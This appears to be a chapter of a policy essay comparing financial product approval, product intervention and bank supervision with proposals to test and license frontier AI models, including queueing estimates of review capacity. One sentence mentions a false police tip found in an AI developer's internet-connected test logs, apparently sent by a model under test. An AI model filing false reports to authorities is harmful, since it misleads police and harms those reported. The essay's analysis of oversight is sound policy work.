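A supervisor who learns of a dangerous product still needs a way to control it. Under pre-market approval, a firm may not sell or release a product until an authority approves it, so the firm has to show that the product is acceptable. Under product intervention, a firm may sell a product until a supervisor bans or restricts it, and the supervisor has to show that the product does harm.

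The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new product. While officials are undecided, a product that needs approval stays off the market, but one that they can only restrict after release stays on sale. Slow approval therefore hurts firms and the customers who would have benefited, while slow intervention hurts people who bought a harmful product and may not complain for years.

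### Europe's limits on binary options and CFDs

A binary option is a bet on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the euro will be above $1.20 in five minutes. The buyer receives a fixed sum if the answer is yes and loses the stake if it is no. A contract for difference (CFD) pays the change in the price of an asset, such as a share or currency, that the customer never owns. Customers put down a small deposit, called margin, to trade a much larger amount, and the ratio of that amount to the deposit is the leverage. Some sellers used to offer leverage of 200:1, so a customer could trade €200,000 with €1,000 and lose the whole deposit if the price moved half a percent against them. National supervisors found that between 74% and 89% of retail CFD accounts (those of ordinary individuals) lost money.

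Cyprus, where many sellers had their offices, began licensing binary-option firms in 2012, and a firm licensed there could sell across the EU. Belgium banned such sales to its own residents in 2016. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gained the power to restrict products on 3 January 2018 and agreed its measures by 27 March. The ban on selling binary options to retail customers began on 2 July and the limits on CFDs on 1 August (ESMA, 2018). Most of the delay came before ESMA had this power, since it took only about seven months to put both measures into effect after gaining it.

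The CFD rules capped leverage at between 30:1 for major currencies and 2:1 for cryptocurrencies. Sellers had to close a customer's positions once the account fell to half the required margin. At 30:1, a customer with €1,000 can hold a €30,000 position, and the forced sale comes after the position falls by about 1.7%. ESMA (2020) explains that it set the caps by working out how much leverage would leave about a 5% chance of a forced sale. The rules also prevented customers from losing more than their account held, banned bonuses for trading, and required each seller to publish the percentage of its retail accounts that lost money.

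The ban on binary options achieved its aim, leaving essentially no authorised retail market for them in the EU. The CFD limits had more mixed results. National supervisors reported fewer accounts, less trading, fewer forced sales and much lower average costs for customers, but the share of accounts that made money barely changed. That is plausible, since a cap on leverage reduces the size of losses but does not make a trade more likely to succeed.

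EU law also lets supervisors restrict a product before anyone has sold it. They still have to show a significant concern, so the burden of proof stays with them. By early 2020, national supervisors had used the new powers only on binary options and CFDs.

ESMA's own measures lasted three months at a time. It renewed them three times and let them lapse in mid-2019, after nearly all national supervisors had adopted permanent versions. Some firms complained that they could not plan around rules that might expire in three months, and the EU has since allowed longer renewals.

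### Australia's figures on retail losses

Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, imposed very similar CFD limits in an order that took effect on 29 March 2021. ASIC's *Response to submissions on CP 348* (2022) gives the best available measurements of a product intervention's effects, because ASIC collected data from 63 sellers before and after the order. The table shows retail customers' results in millions of Australian dollars.

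| Period | Losses | Profits | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2020 | 956 | 363 | 593 |
| July–September 2020 | 869 | 307 | 562 |
| October–December 2020 | 593 | 506 | 87 |
| January–28 March 2021 | 611 | 369 | 242 |
| 29 March–June 2021 (order in force) | 177 | 156 | 21 |
| July–September 2021 (order in force) | 186 | 141 | 45 |

In ASIC's main comparison, customers' average net loss per quarter fell 91% after the order, from A$371 million to A$33 million. Sellers objected that the earlier period included the market turmoil of spring 2020. Compared with only the last two quarters before the order, the fall is still about 80%. The profits of customers who made money also fell, by about 62%.

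Some of the fall came from the loss of half the active retail accounts, mostly because foreign customers left. But the net loss per active account also fell, from about A$725 a quarter before the order to about A$180 in the last quarter measured. Forced sales fell by 87%.

To rule out market conditions as the cause, ASIC compared retail customers with wholesale customers, to whom the order did not apply. The share of retail accounts losing money fell from 64% to 54%, while the share of wholesale accounts doing so rose from 62% to 65%. The method is reasonable except that customers could move between the two groups. ASIC found that most new wholesale accounts belonged to former retail customers. If the heaviest traders moved, some of the losses shifted to the wholesale group.

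ASIC has extended the order to 23 May 2027, when it will lapse unless ASIC remakes it. ASIC still had to supervise the sellers, and ASIC (2026) reported that a review of the industry had produced nearly A$40 million in refunds to investors.

### Customers who moved to other sellers

Both regulators saw customers get around the limits. In Europe, more people asked their brokers to treat them as professionals, and some brokers encouraged them to. Brokers also referred customers to companies outside the EU or sold much the same bet in another legal form. Some customers moved to turbo certificates, which are leveraged bets sold as securities that the CFD rules did not cover.

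In Australia, 23 of the 32 investors who wrote to ASIC had applied to become wholesale customers, though people who write to a regulator are probably keener traders than most. Six sellers moved about 50,000 foreign customers to offshore subsidiaries in the two months around the start of the order. One seller estimated that up to a third of Australian traders did some or all of their trading offshore, while a market survey found that 10% had moved because of the order. ASIC's data support the lower figure, since there were more active Australian accounts than a year earlier.

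If a tenth of customers moved offshore, that would not offset an 80% fall in losses. But those who leave no longer have any of the protections, including the rule that they can't lose more than their account holds, and they may be the ones who trade most.

### Britain's ban on crypto derivatives

In January 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned firms from selling retail customers cryptocurrency derivatives and exchange-traded notes that track cryptocurrency prices. The FCA thought ordinary buyers could not value these products reliably and estimated that the ban would save them about £53 million a year.

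People in Britain could still buy the cryptocurrencies themselves, often from exchanges that the FCA did not supervise in any depth. The FCA's surveys found that 4.4% of adults owned some in early 2021 and 12% in August 2024. The ban didn't cause that rise. Its odd result was that people could buy bitcoin on an app but not a note tracking bitcoin through a regulated broker.

In October 2025 the FCA let retail customers buy the notes again, if a recognised British exchange listed them. It said the market had matured and buyers understood the products better. It kept the ban on derivatives. Officials can therefore correct an intervention that turns out too broad, though in this case it took almost five years.

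### Rules written after the mortgage crisis

Since January 2019 the EU has banned re-securitisation, the repackaging of tranches into new pools, except in special cases such as winding up a failing bank. The ban's effect is unknown because investors had abandoned such products more than eleven years earlier. Its main value is that it would stop them coming back.

Risk retention rules require a firm that securitises loans to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, so that it loses money if the loans are bad. In the United States the rule took effect for home loans in December 2015 and for other loans a year later. The economist Craig Furfine found that commercial mortgages written under the rule were safer, with smaller loans relative to the property's value and more income to cover the payments, but that borrowers paid markedly higher interest. The rule has little effect on home loans, because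 regulators exempted those that met a standard most already met. In 2018 a federal appeals court also ruled that it did not apply to many managers of corporate loan pools, because they bought the loans for the pools on the open market and had never held them themselves.

The US ability-to-repay rule extended the Federal Reserve's 2008 test to nearly all mortgages from January 2014. Lenders get legal protection for loans that meet a "qualified mortgage" standard, which excludes interest-only periods and growing debt. The rule would have restricted option ARMs. Anthony DeFusco, Stephanie Johnson and John Mondragon studied large loans to borrowers whose debts were just too high relative to their incomes to meet the standard. Interest rates on those loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but 15% of the lending disappeared and 20% of the remaining borrowers took on less debt. They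 estimated that this reduction in debt would have lowered defaults in the housing crisis only slightly. Perhaps the limit on debt relative to income could not have been expected to do much, since the dangerous features of the 2005 loans were the low early payments and the missing proof of income.

### Two proposals to license financial products

In *License to Deal* (2012), the legal scholar Saule Omarova proposed requiring firms to get approval for complex financial products before selling them. To get approval, a firm would have to show that the product served a real economic purpose, that the firm could manage the product's risks, and that the product would not endanger the financial system or otherwise harm the public.

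From the 1970s, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission approved new futures contracts only if the exchange could show that they served an economic purpose. Congress dropped the requirement in 2000 and let exchanges certify for themselves that their contracts complied with the law. In December 2017, two Chicago exchanges used that procedure to launch the first major bitcoin futures, near the top of the price boom, and the commission had no vote on whether the contracts were worthwhile.

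In *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed an agency that would approve financial products as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. They drew on an old principle in insurance law that people may not insure a stranger's house or life, because doing so is a bet. The agency would approve a product if people were likely to use it mainly to reduce risk, and reject it if they were likely to use it mainly to gamble. For example, a farmer and a baker who agree on next year's wheat price both reduce their risk. Two traders who disagree about the price each expect to win, but one's gain is the other's loss, and both take on more risk and pay fees.

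Approval before release is difficult because the same contract can do both jobs, and an agency would have to predict who will buy it before anyone has. Robert Litan, an economist then at the Brookings Institution, had already argued in 2010 against screening financial products in advance like drugs. He thought it would discourage useful inventions and preferred that regulators react faster once trouble appeared. The history of exotic mortgages gives little support for relying on faster reaction, because the Federal Reserve was slow to use a power it already had.

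Approval might not have done better. An agency reviewing the option ARM in the 1980s, when lenders still aimed it at wealthy borrowers, would have had good grounds to approve it. The harm came twenty years later, when lenders sold it to a wider range of borrowers. CDOs would have had AAA ratings and a respectable purpose, spreading risk among many investors. To refuse them, officials would have needed a better model of mortgage defaults than the rating agencies had. Omarova's requirement that the firm prove its case would have helped here, because nobody had data on how subprime loans performed in a bad year.

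One-time approval is therefore weak protection against changes in how people use a product. Approval could work better if it limited who may buy the product and required the seller to apply again before widening that group.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try a new product on a limited number of real customers while a supervisor monitors the trial, sometimes with some rules relaxed. It is a form of small-scale approval, since the firm has to apply and the supervisor sets the conditions. The FCA opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016. In its first year, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 ran tests.

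Most studies measure how the firms performed. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche found that firms entering the British sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than comparable firms, and were about 50% more likely to raise any at all. Investors apparently learned something from the supervisor's selection. The FCA reported that around 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group later launched more widely.

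Neither result shows whether customers of sandbox firms were harmed less. A launch rate of 90% could mean that testing fixed the problems or that it rarely stopped anyone. The 41 tests a year are also few compared with the number of products that firms launched without applying. The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes, mainly for companies building AI products, and they will face the same limit.

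### Claude Mythos Preview and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, citing a leap in the model's ability to break into computer systems. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI later judged from the public evidence that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

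Anthropic imposed this restriction itself, and nobody outside the company had the authority to require it or end it. On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The arrangement resembles the CFD rules, with an unrestricted product for approved professionals and a limited one for the public. Europe's and Australia's experience suggests that the public may get around the limits. Once the unrestricted version is worth having, many customers will apply for professional status, and the sellers who grant that status earn more by approving them.

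*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked shift in the US policy debate after the Mythos announcement, most visible among Trump administration officials who had previously dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI. An early draft of an executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The White House dropped it in May, according to The Next Web, and the president signed a smaller order on 2 June. The signed order asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says companies should also prepare for a classified benchmarking process.

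Participation is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences, preclearance or permits for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes. Mandatory testing would need an act of Congress. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for leaving companies free to release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

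### Who does the testing

A small office in the Commerce Department, which most people still know as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is mainly responsible for the testing. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, as *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026) reported. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release if it finds problems.

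CAISI also has a budget of only about $10 million a year, according to Kornbluh (2026) in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, against the $2.1 billion that the FDA spends overseeing drugs. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, close to the 46 flagship models a year that seven AI developers were releasing in early 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because the FDA's money also pays for inspecting factories and reviewing generic medicines. Still, if CAISI spent its whole budget on those 46 models, it would have about $217,000 for each.

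### The approval bills of 2025 and 2026

The strictest proposal in Congress came from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme and bar developers from selling an advanced system across state lines until it met the safety criteria. This would be full approval before release, with the burden on the developer. Policy experts told Biometric Update, in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, that the details would be the difficult part.

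The bills of 2026 mostly stop short of this. On 19 November Beyer, his fellow Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Kornbluh, a former US ambassador who supports the bill, reports that testers assigned by the government would check models before release or before broad use inside the company. The EU rules may miss such internal use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger". So the bill looks closer to a compulsory inspection than to FDA approval, although the sponsors are still revising the text.

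Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026), summarising a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The bill would control models before release, but the government would have to justify each block, so a model that officials had no time to examine would go on sale.

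Two more House bills deal with models already in use. The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Licensed private verifiers would monitor the largest developers and have to refer any such risk they found to the Secretary within 72 hours (Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar emergency power and require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models. Its sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)).

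An emergency power is quick to use only if someone has decided beforehand what counts as an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that "serious and immediate danger" is a judgement, not a measurement, and that the emergency shutdown power recommended to California's governor in November also depends on judgement. The Office of Thrift Supervision's powers also lacked a measurable trigger.

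Some states may move before Congress. The Massachusetts Senate voted in July to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version has no such requirement, and the bill will fail unless the two chambers agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). A federal law could override state laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written because of this provision.

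### Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

In a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?*, Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote the standard history of the FDA's power over medicines, define approval regulation as a licence that depends on experiments the firm must carry out first. They argue that it would suit frontier AI poorly if legislators simply copied it.

Approval before release is harder to apply to AI models than to drugs. A drug company sells the same chemical it tested, but an AI model changes after release, and its behaviour depends on the tools and instructions that other companies add, so it is hard to define what the agency would be approving. Doctors know roughly which harms to look for in a drug trial, while people disagree about what harms AI might cause. A model that attacks computers can also hurt people who never used it, whereas a drug's side effects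 stay with the patient. Finally, many firms share in building and running an AI product, so approving one of them leaves the others unchecked.

The point about definition seems the most serious, and the CFD rules partly answer it. ESMA limited features that any seller could check, such as leverage and bonuses, rather than approving CFDs one by one. An AI supervisor could likewise require particular safeguards for every model that can find and exploit software flaws, however often the developer updates it. This works only for dangers that someone has already identified and can test for.

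The risk of harm to outsiders, however, strengthens the argument for approval. CFD customers chose the product and bore the losses themselves, so waiting for evidence was tolerable. If a model can do severe damage to third parties within days of release, a ban six months later comes too late. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval in the future, and expect better testing methods and experience with lighter regulation to remove some of the obstacles.

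### A queue of 26 models

Suppose an agency must approve every new model from six developers. Each developer submits one every eight weeks, and the agency finishes one review every four weeks. In each four-week period, the agency receives three models and reviews one, so the queue grows by two. After a year, or 13 such periods, the developers have submitted 39 models, the agency has reviewed 13, and 26 are waiting.

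A model that joins the queue at that point waits 104 weeks (26 × 4) for its review to begin. By then, its developer would have 13 newer models.

Each developer would withdraw its queued model when it had a better one, so at most six models would be waiting instead of 26, and each developer would get one approval about every 24 weeks. The agency would cut releases by two-thirds without rejecting any model. The queue would delay harmless models as much as dangerous ones. Some people would welcome the delay as a way to slow AI down, but a legislature with that aim could set the pace openly.

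A review deadline prevents a queue but allows models to be released without approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework for mandatory pre-release evaluation in which developers may release a model if CAISI does not finish in time, and concludes that the requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". In the example, a four-week deadline would let developers release about 26 of the 39 models without a completed review.

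Deadlines also affect completed reviews. Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last weeks before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems after release than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the analysis. If the effect is real, it is presumably worse for an office with a tenth of the staff it needs.

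### More staff

Three review teams working at once could just keep up with three models every four weeks if the models arrived at regular intervals and each review took exactly four weeks. Neither is likely. Developers tend to release models in clusters, in response to each other, and on 22 September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released three between them.

When arrivals and review times vary, some spare capacity is essential. For a single team, the standard formula is:

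average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the team is busy. At u = 0.5 the wait equals one review. At u = 0.9 it is nine reviews, or 36 weeks. The table uses this formula and its equivalent for several teams, assuming that arrivals are random and reviews take four weeks on average.

| Arrangement | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
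|---|---|---|
| One team reviews every model | Overloaded | Grows without limit |
| Three teams review every model | 100% | Grows without limit |
| Four teams review every model | 75% | 2 weeks |
| Five teams review every model | 60% | 3 days |
| One team reviews a quarter of the models | 75% | 12 weeks |
| Two teams review a third of the models | 50% | 9 days |

Five teams is within reason. METR's work inside Anthropic in the autumn took the equivalent of about two and a half people for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. An agency that spent as much time on each of 39 models would need about 24 full-time testers. It would have to compete with AI companies to hire them, and CAISI's whole budget, which also has to cover computing, comes to about $420,000 per tester.

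The FDA used fees to solve a similar problem. From 1992, Congress let it charge drug companies on condition that it met targets for review speed, and its review times roughly halved over the next decade. Drug companies can't take their fees to another agency, whereas the banks that paid the Office of Thrift Supervision could.

Each review would still take four weeks even with more staff. At METR's estimated rate, the time horizon grows by about a fifth in four weeks, so approved models would be slightly behind the best unreleased ones. That seems acceptable in exchange for a check on the most dangerous abilities. The rising pace of releases is a bigger worry. Four teams would fall behind if the six developers each released models more often than every six weeks, and Google already does.

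### Reviewing only large changes

The EU's Code of Practice already contains a version of this remedy. A developer that has fully assessed one model can treat a later one as "similarly safe or safer" and test it much less. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on the relevant risk benchmarks, raise no new danger scenarios, and have no known difference in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. The developer makes this judgement itself and reports it to the AI Office, which does not have to agree before the model goes on sale.

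Reviewing only the large changes could save an approval agency a lot of work, but the saving may be smaller than hoped. In the table, a single team that reviews only one model in four still has an average wait of 12 weeks. The agency also has to identify which models are large changes. If a quick check of each model took two days, 39 checks would take about 16 weeks of the team's year and leave time for nine full reviews.

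The size of an improvement is also a poor guide to its risk. The two incremental models Willison describes from November 2025 made coding agents dependable. A developer could also split one large improvement into several small ones, each below the threshold for full review, as lenders trimmed their fees to stay below the Federal Reserve's triggers in 2001. The agency could counter that by comparing each model with the last one it fully reviewed, not with the latest release, so that small improvements add up.

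### Accredited testers

An agency could also license outside testers and let developers pay for as many reviews as they need, so that testing capacity grows with the number of models. Private testers might favor whoever hires them, a problem familiar from credit ratings. Beyer and Jacobs' plan would remove that incentive by having the government assign the testers.

Europe has long used this system for medical devices, whose makers choose and pay private "notified bodies" to certify them. One of these bodies, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone until French inspectors discovered this in 2010. The EU then tightened the rules, and many notified bodies did not qualify under them. By October 2022 device makers had filed more than 8,000 applications, and the remaining bodies had issued fewer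 than 2,000 certificates. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines by several years to prevent shortages of devices that hospitals needed.

Accreditation moves the queue to the testers, and it shortens the queue only if enough of them can meet a strict standard. Few organisations today can test a frontier model for dangerous hacking or biological abilities, and a government that licensed weaker testers to clear the backlog would repeat the mistake made with PIP. A sensible start would be to require a full review only for models that could cause severe harm to outsiders, have the government assign the tester, and restrict particular features of other models. That would still need several testing teams, and CAISI can now afford perhaps one or two.

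## Supervising the firm: continuous oversight and automatic limits

An agency that approves every AI model has more work with each release, while one that supervises the developers has the same six firms to follow whether they release 39 models a year or 100. Bank supervisors mostly take the second approach, seldom approving particular kinds of loans but monitoring the banks that make them. They also rely on automatic limits, which are requirements that tighten when a measurement crosses a set level, without a new decision by officials.

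### What examiners can see

Nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing and limit it directly, as an environmental agency can with the smoke from a factory. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that bank rules therefore set requirements for measurable substitutes, such as capital (the owners' money) and ready cash. In his view, the job of supervisors is to check whether these substitutes still indicate what the people who wrote the rules assumed. A bank can hold the required capital against its mortgages and still be in danger if it never checked the borrowers' incomes.

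Each of the largest US banks has a dedicated team of supervisors. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full-time on each of the eight largest banking groups. The OCC keeps examiners in the big banks' offices, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. The teams read a bank's internal risk reports, some of which arrive daily. They can ask for almost any document, attend meetings and question staff at every level. They usually judge how well the bank manages its risks, but they go through the loan files themselves when the bank's answers don't convince them.

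Bank examiners' findings are confidential, and a bank may not even publish its own rating. Secrecy encourages bankers to speak frankly and avoids frightening depositors, but it also means that complaints come mostly from banks. A bank that finds its examiners too harsh can go to the head of the agency or to a friendly member of Congress, whereas outsiders seldom learn that examiners have been too lenient. In January 2006 the bank agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties attacked it at a hearing that September. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans.

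Good evidence suggests that close supervision makes banks safer. In 1983 the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not move. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found that the lenders it supervised then grew faster, took more risks and failed more often than similar lenders elsewhere.

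### Fourteen dealers and 153,860 unconfirmed trades

A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The amount these contracts insured rose from nearly $1 trillion at the end of 2001 to over $34 trillion five years later, according to GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007). It doubled about once a year, twice as fast as nonprime lending.

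The dealers' paperwork could not keep up with trading. After a trade, a dealer typically faxed the terms to the other side, which compared them with its own record, signed them and faxed them back. Hedge funds added to the backlog by transferring their side of a trade to another firm without telling the dealer, who might find out 90 days later, when a payment arrived from a firm it didn't recognize. These transfers made up 13% of trading in September 2005 but 40% of the confirmations that were more than 30 days old.

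At the end of that month, 14 major dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, more than they had made in the whole month, and 97,650 of them were over 30 days old. A British official called the backlog "an accident waiting to happen". An error in an unconfirmed trade might stay hidden until a bond defaulted and the two sides disagreed about who owed what.

A dealer that refused the hedge funds' transfers would have lost the funds' business to rivals. Supervisors were constrained too. US bank examiners had known about backlogs at individual banks since late 2003, and the SEC had known since late 2004, but none of them oversaw all 14 dealers or had figures for the whole industry. US law did not regulate the contracts themselves, so officials could act only through their authority over the firms.

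On 15 September 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the 14 dealers together with their American and foreign supervisors. The dealers promised to cut in stages the number of confirmations more than 30 days old from its level at the end of September.

| Deadline | Promised cut | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2006 | 30% | 54% for the group, and every dealer met the target |
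| 30 April 2006 | 50% | The group had already passed this in January |
| 30 June 2006 | 70% | More than 80% on average |

The January result comes from the New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Progress in Credit Derivatives Markets* (2006), and the June result from ThinkAdvisor's *CDS Backlog Slashed, Industry Groups Confirm* (2006). By the end of October 2006, according to GAO, the dealers had cut the old confirmations by 94%, to about 5,500. They moved more trades onto an electronic system, which handled 46% of their volume in September 2005 and 62% in January 2006. They also agreed that a hedge fund must get the dealer's consent before transferring a trade. IFR's *Derivatives 2005* reported that each dealer would send its main supervisor the same monthly figures, including how many trades were unconfirmed and for how long, which let officials see the entire backlog for the first time.

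Most of the delay came before the meeting. Examiners had known of the problem for nearly two years, while the remedy took 13 months. It helped that the late trades were easy to count and that the dealers wanted to be rid of them. Because the dealers shared a deadline, none lost customers by complying. Supervisors can't expect such cooperation when they ask firms to give up profits.

The drive did not address whether the sellers of this insurance could pay. AIG, which was not among the 14, had insured roughly $80 billion of CDOs, and its losses on them led to its rescue in 2008.

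AI developers have a backlog too, of unread test logs. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip in its logs. A supervisor could ask the leading developers to report each month how many transcripts of internet-connected tests they had left unread for more than a week, and then agree with them on dates for reducing that number. Like the dealers, the developers might accept this burden because their rivals would bear it at the same time.

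### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors who use judgement will sometimes rate the same bank differently. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) measured this using state-chartered US banks, which federal and state examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones. The researchers found that state examiners gave more weight to the local economy and sometimes had fewer resources, but found no sign that these examiners hoped for jobs at the banks. An AI developer that answered to both New York and the EU would probably get different verdicts too, which would annoy the developer but expose a lenient supervisor.

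At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners found many of the problems but were too slow to make the bank fix them. The bank quadrupled in size in a few years by serving technology start-ups. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. It had put much of their money into long-dated government bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It had also dropped its protection against rising rates and had no chief risk officer for most of its final year.

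In November 2021, examiners issued six findings about the bank's access to cash. In July 2022, the bank failed its own test of whether it could survive 30 days of withdrawals. According to Tarullo, the supervisors may have accepted its argument that the shortfall was only "operational". When its models gave worrying results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and the examiners did not respond quickly or firmly. They lowered its management rating in August 2022 and began drafting an informal agreement with the bank, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. The Federal Reserve's own review counted 31 unresolved findings at that point, about three times the average for similar banks.

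On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion overnight, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

Part of this delay came from the examiners concentrating on how the bank managed its cash and missing how much value its bonds had lost, apparently because government bonds seemed safe. Most of the rest was time spent deciding what to do, as at Washington Mutual.

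Tarullo expects such failures to recur even under agency heads who want strict supervision. In good times few voters or politicians want banks to lend less. The average examiner probably lacks the expertise to find hidden risks at a very large bank, and agency heads cannot easily check an examiner's judgement. If agency heads respond by standardising the work, examiners have less reason to use their judgement. He doubts that many examiners go easy on banks to win jobs there, since a bank would rather hire a rigorous analyst.

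Tarullo admits that the public sees supervisors' failures but almost never their successes, and that any decision looks worse once a bank has collapsed. Still, three of the 30 largest US banks failed within about two months. He thinks small reforms would help only a little, and suggests that AI tools for examiners may be the "best bet". Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve has said it will cut its supervisory staff by 30%.

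### Limits that tighten without a decision

A bank's capital requirement works this way, because it rises with the risk weights of the bank's assets. The basic international minimum is:

required capital = 8% × the sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

Suppose a bank has $600 million of business loans weighted at 100%, $300 million of mortgages at 50% and $100 million of US government bonds at zero. Its weighted assets are $750 million, so it needs $60 million of capital. If it sells the bonds and lends the money to businesses, the requirement rises to $68 million without any official having to notice the change or argue with the bank about it.

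After the savings and loan crisis, in which officials had let insolvent lenders stay open, Congress passed a law in 1991 to force supervisors to act. The law sorts banks by how much capital they have and prescribes steps for each level. The table leaves out several other ratios that a bank must also meet.

| Capital | What follows |
|---|---|
| 10% of weighted assets or more | No restrictions |
| 8% to 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
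| 6% to 8% | It must submit a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Below 6% | The supervisor must impose at least one tougher measure, such as ordering the bank to raise money or find a buyer |
| Equity of 2% of total assets or less | The supervisor must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

The countercyclical buffer, introduced after 2008, is only partly automatic. It adds up to 2.5 percentage points to the capital requirement when lending grows unusually fast, so that banks build up reserves in a boom and can use them in a slump. International guidance compares total credit, as a share of the economy, with its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero until credit is 2 percentage points above trend, and it reaches the maximum at 10 points:

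buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. National authorities may set a different buffer but should explain their choice in public. Britain announced an increase in March 2016 and cancelled it that July, after the vote to leave the EU. It raised the buffer later and cut it to zero when the pandemic began in March 2020. The United States has had the power to raise its buffer since 2016 but had not used it by the end of 2025.

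| Limit | What it takes out of officials' hands | What they still decide | How banks get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital requirement | Whether a riskier bank needs more capital | The weight for each type of asset | Choosing assets or models with flattering weights |
| 1991 forced action | Whether to act once capital is low | How to value the bank's assets, and whether to act sooner | Delaying the recognition of losses |
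| Countercyclical buffer | Little, beyond having to explain themselves | Whether and when to raise it | Lending through firms that the buffer does not cover |

Banks have had decades to learn how to avoid capital rules. Tarullo recalls that early rules put no capital charge on credit lines of up to a year, and a large share of credit lines soon ran for just under a year. Regulators closed that gap after 2008. Now some banks reportedly offer "uncommitted" lines, which escape the charge, and privately assure customers that they will honour them. Only an examiner inside the bank is likely to discover these assurances.

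Banks may also use their own models to estimate risk. In January 2012 a JPMorgan trading unit adopted a model that halved its reported risk, and the unit's trades lost about $6 billion that year. International standards now limit how much a bank can gain from using its own models by requiring its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

The 1991 rule acts too late if measured capital lags behind the trouble. GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that had gone through forced action for low capital since 2008 and then failed had caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund, the kind of loss the rule was supposed to prevent. Silicon Valley Bank never triggered the rule. It reported $15 billion of capital at the end of 2022, but it would have been $3 billion short if it had valued its bonds at market prices. All but the largest banks were allowed to leave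 such losses out of their reported capital.

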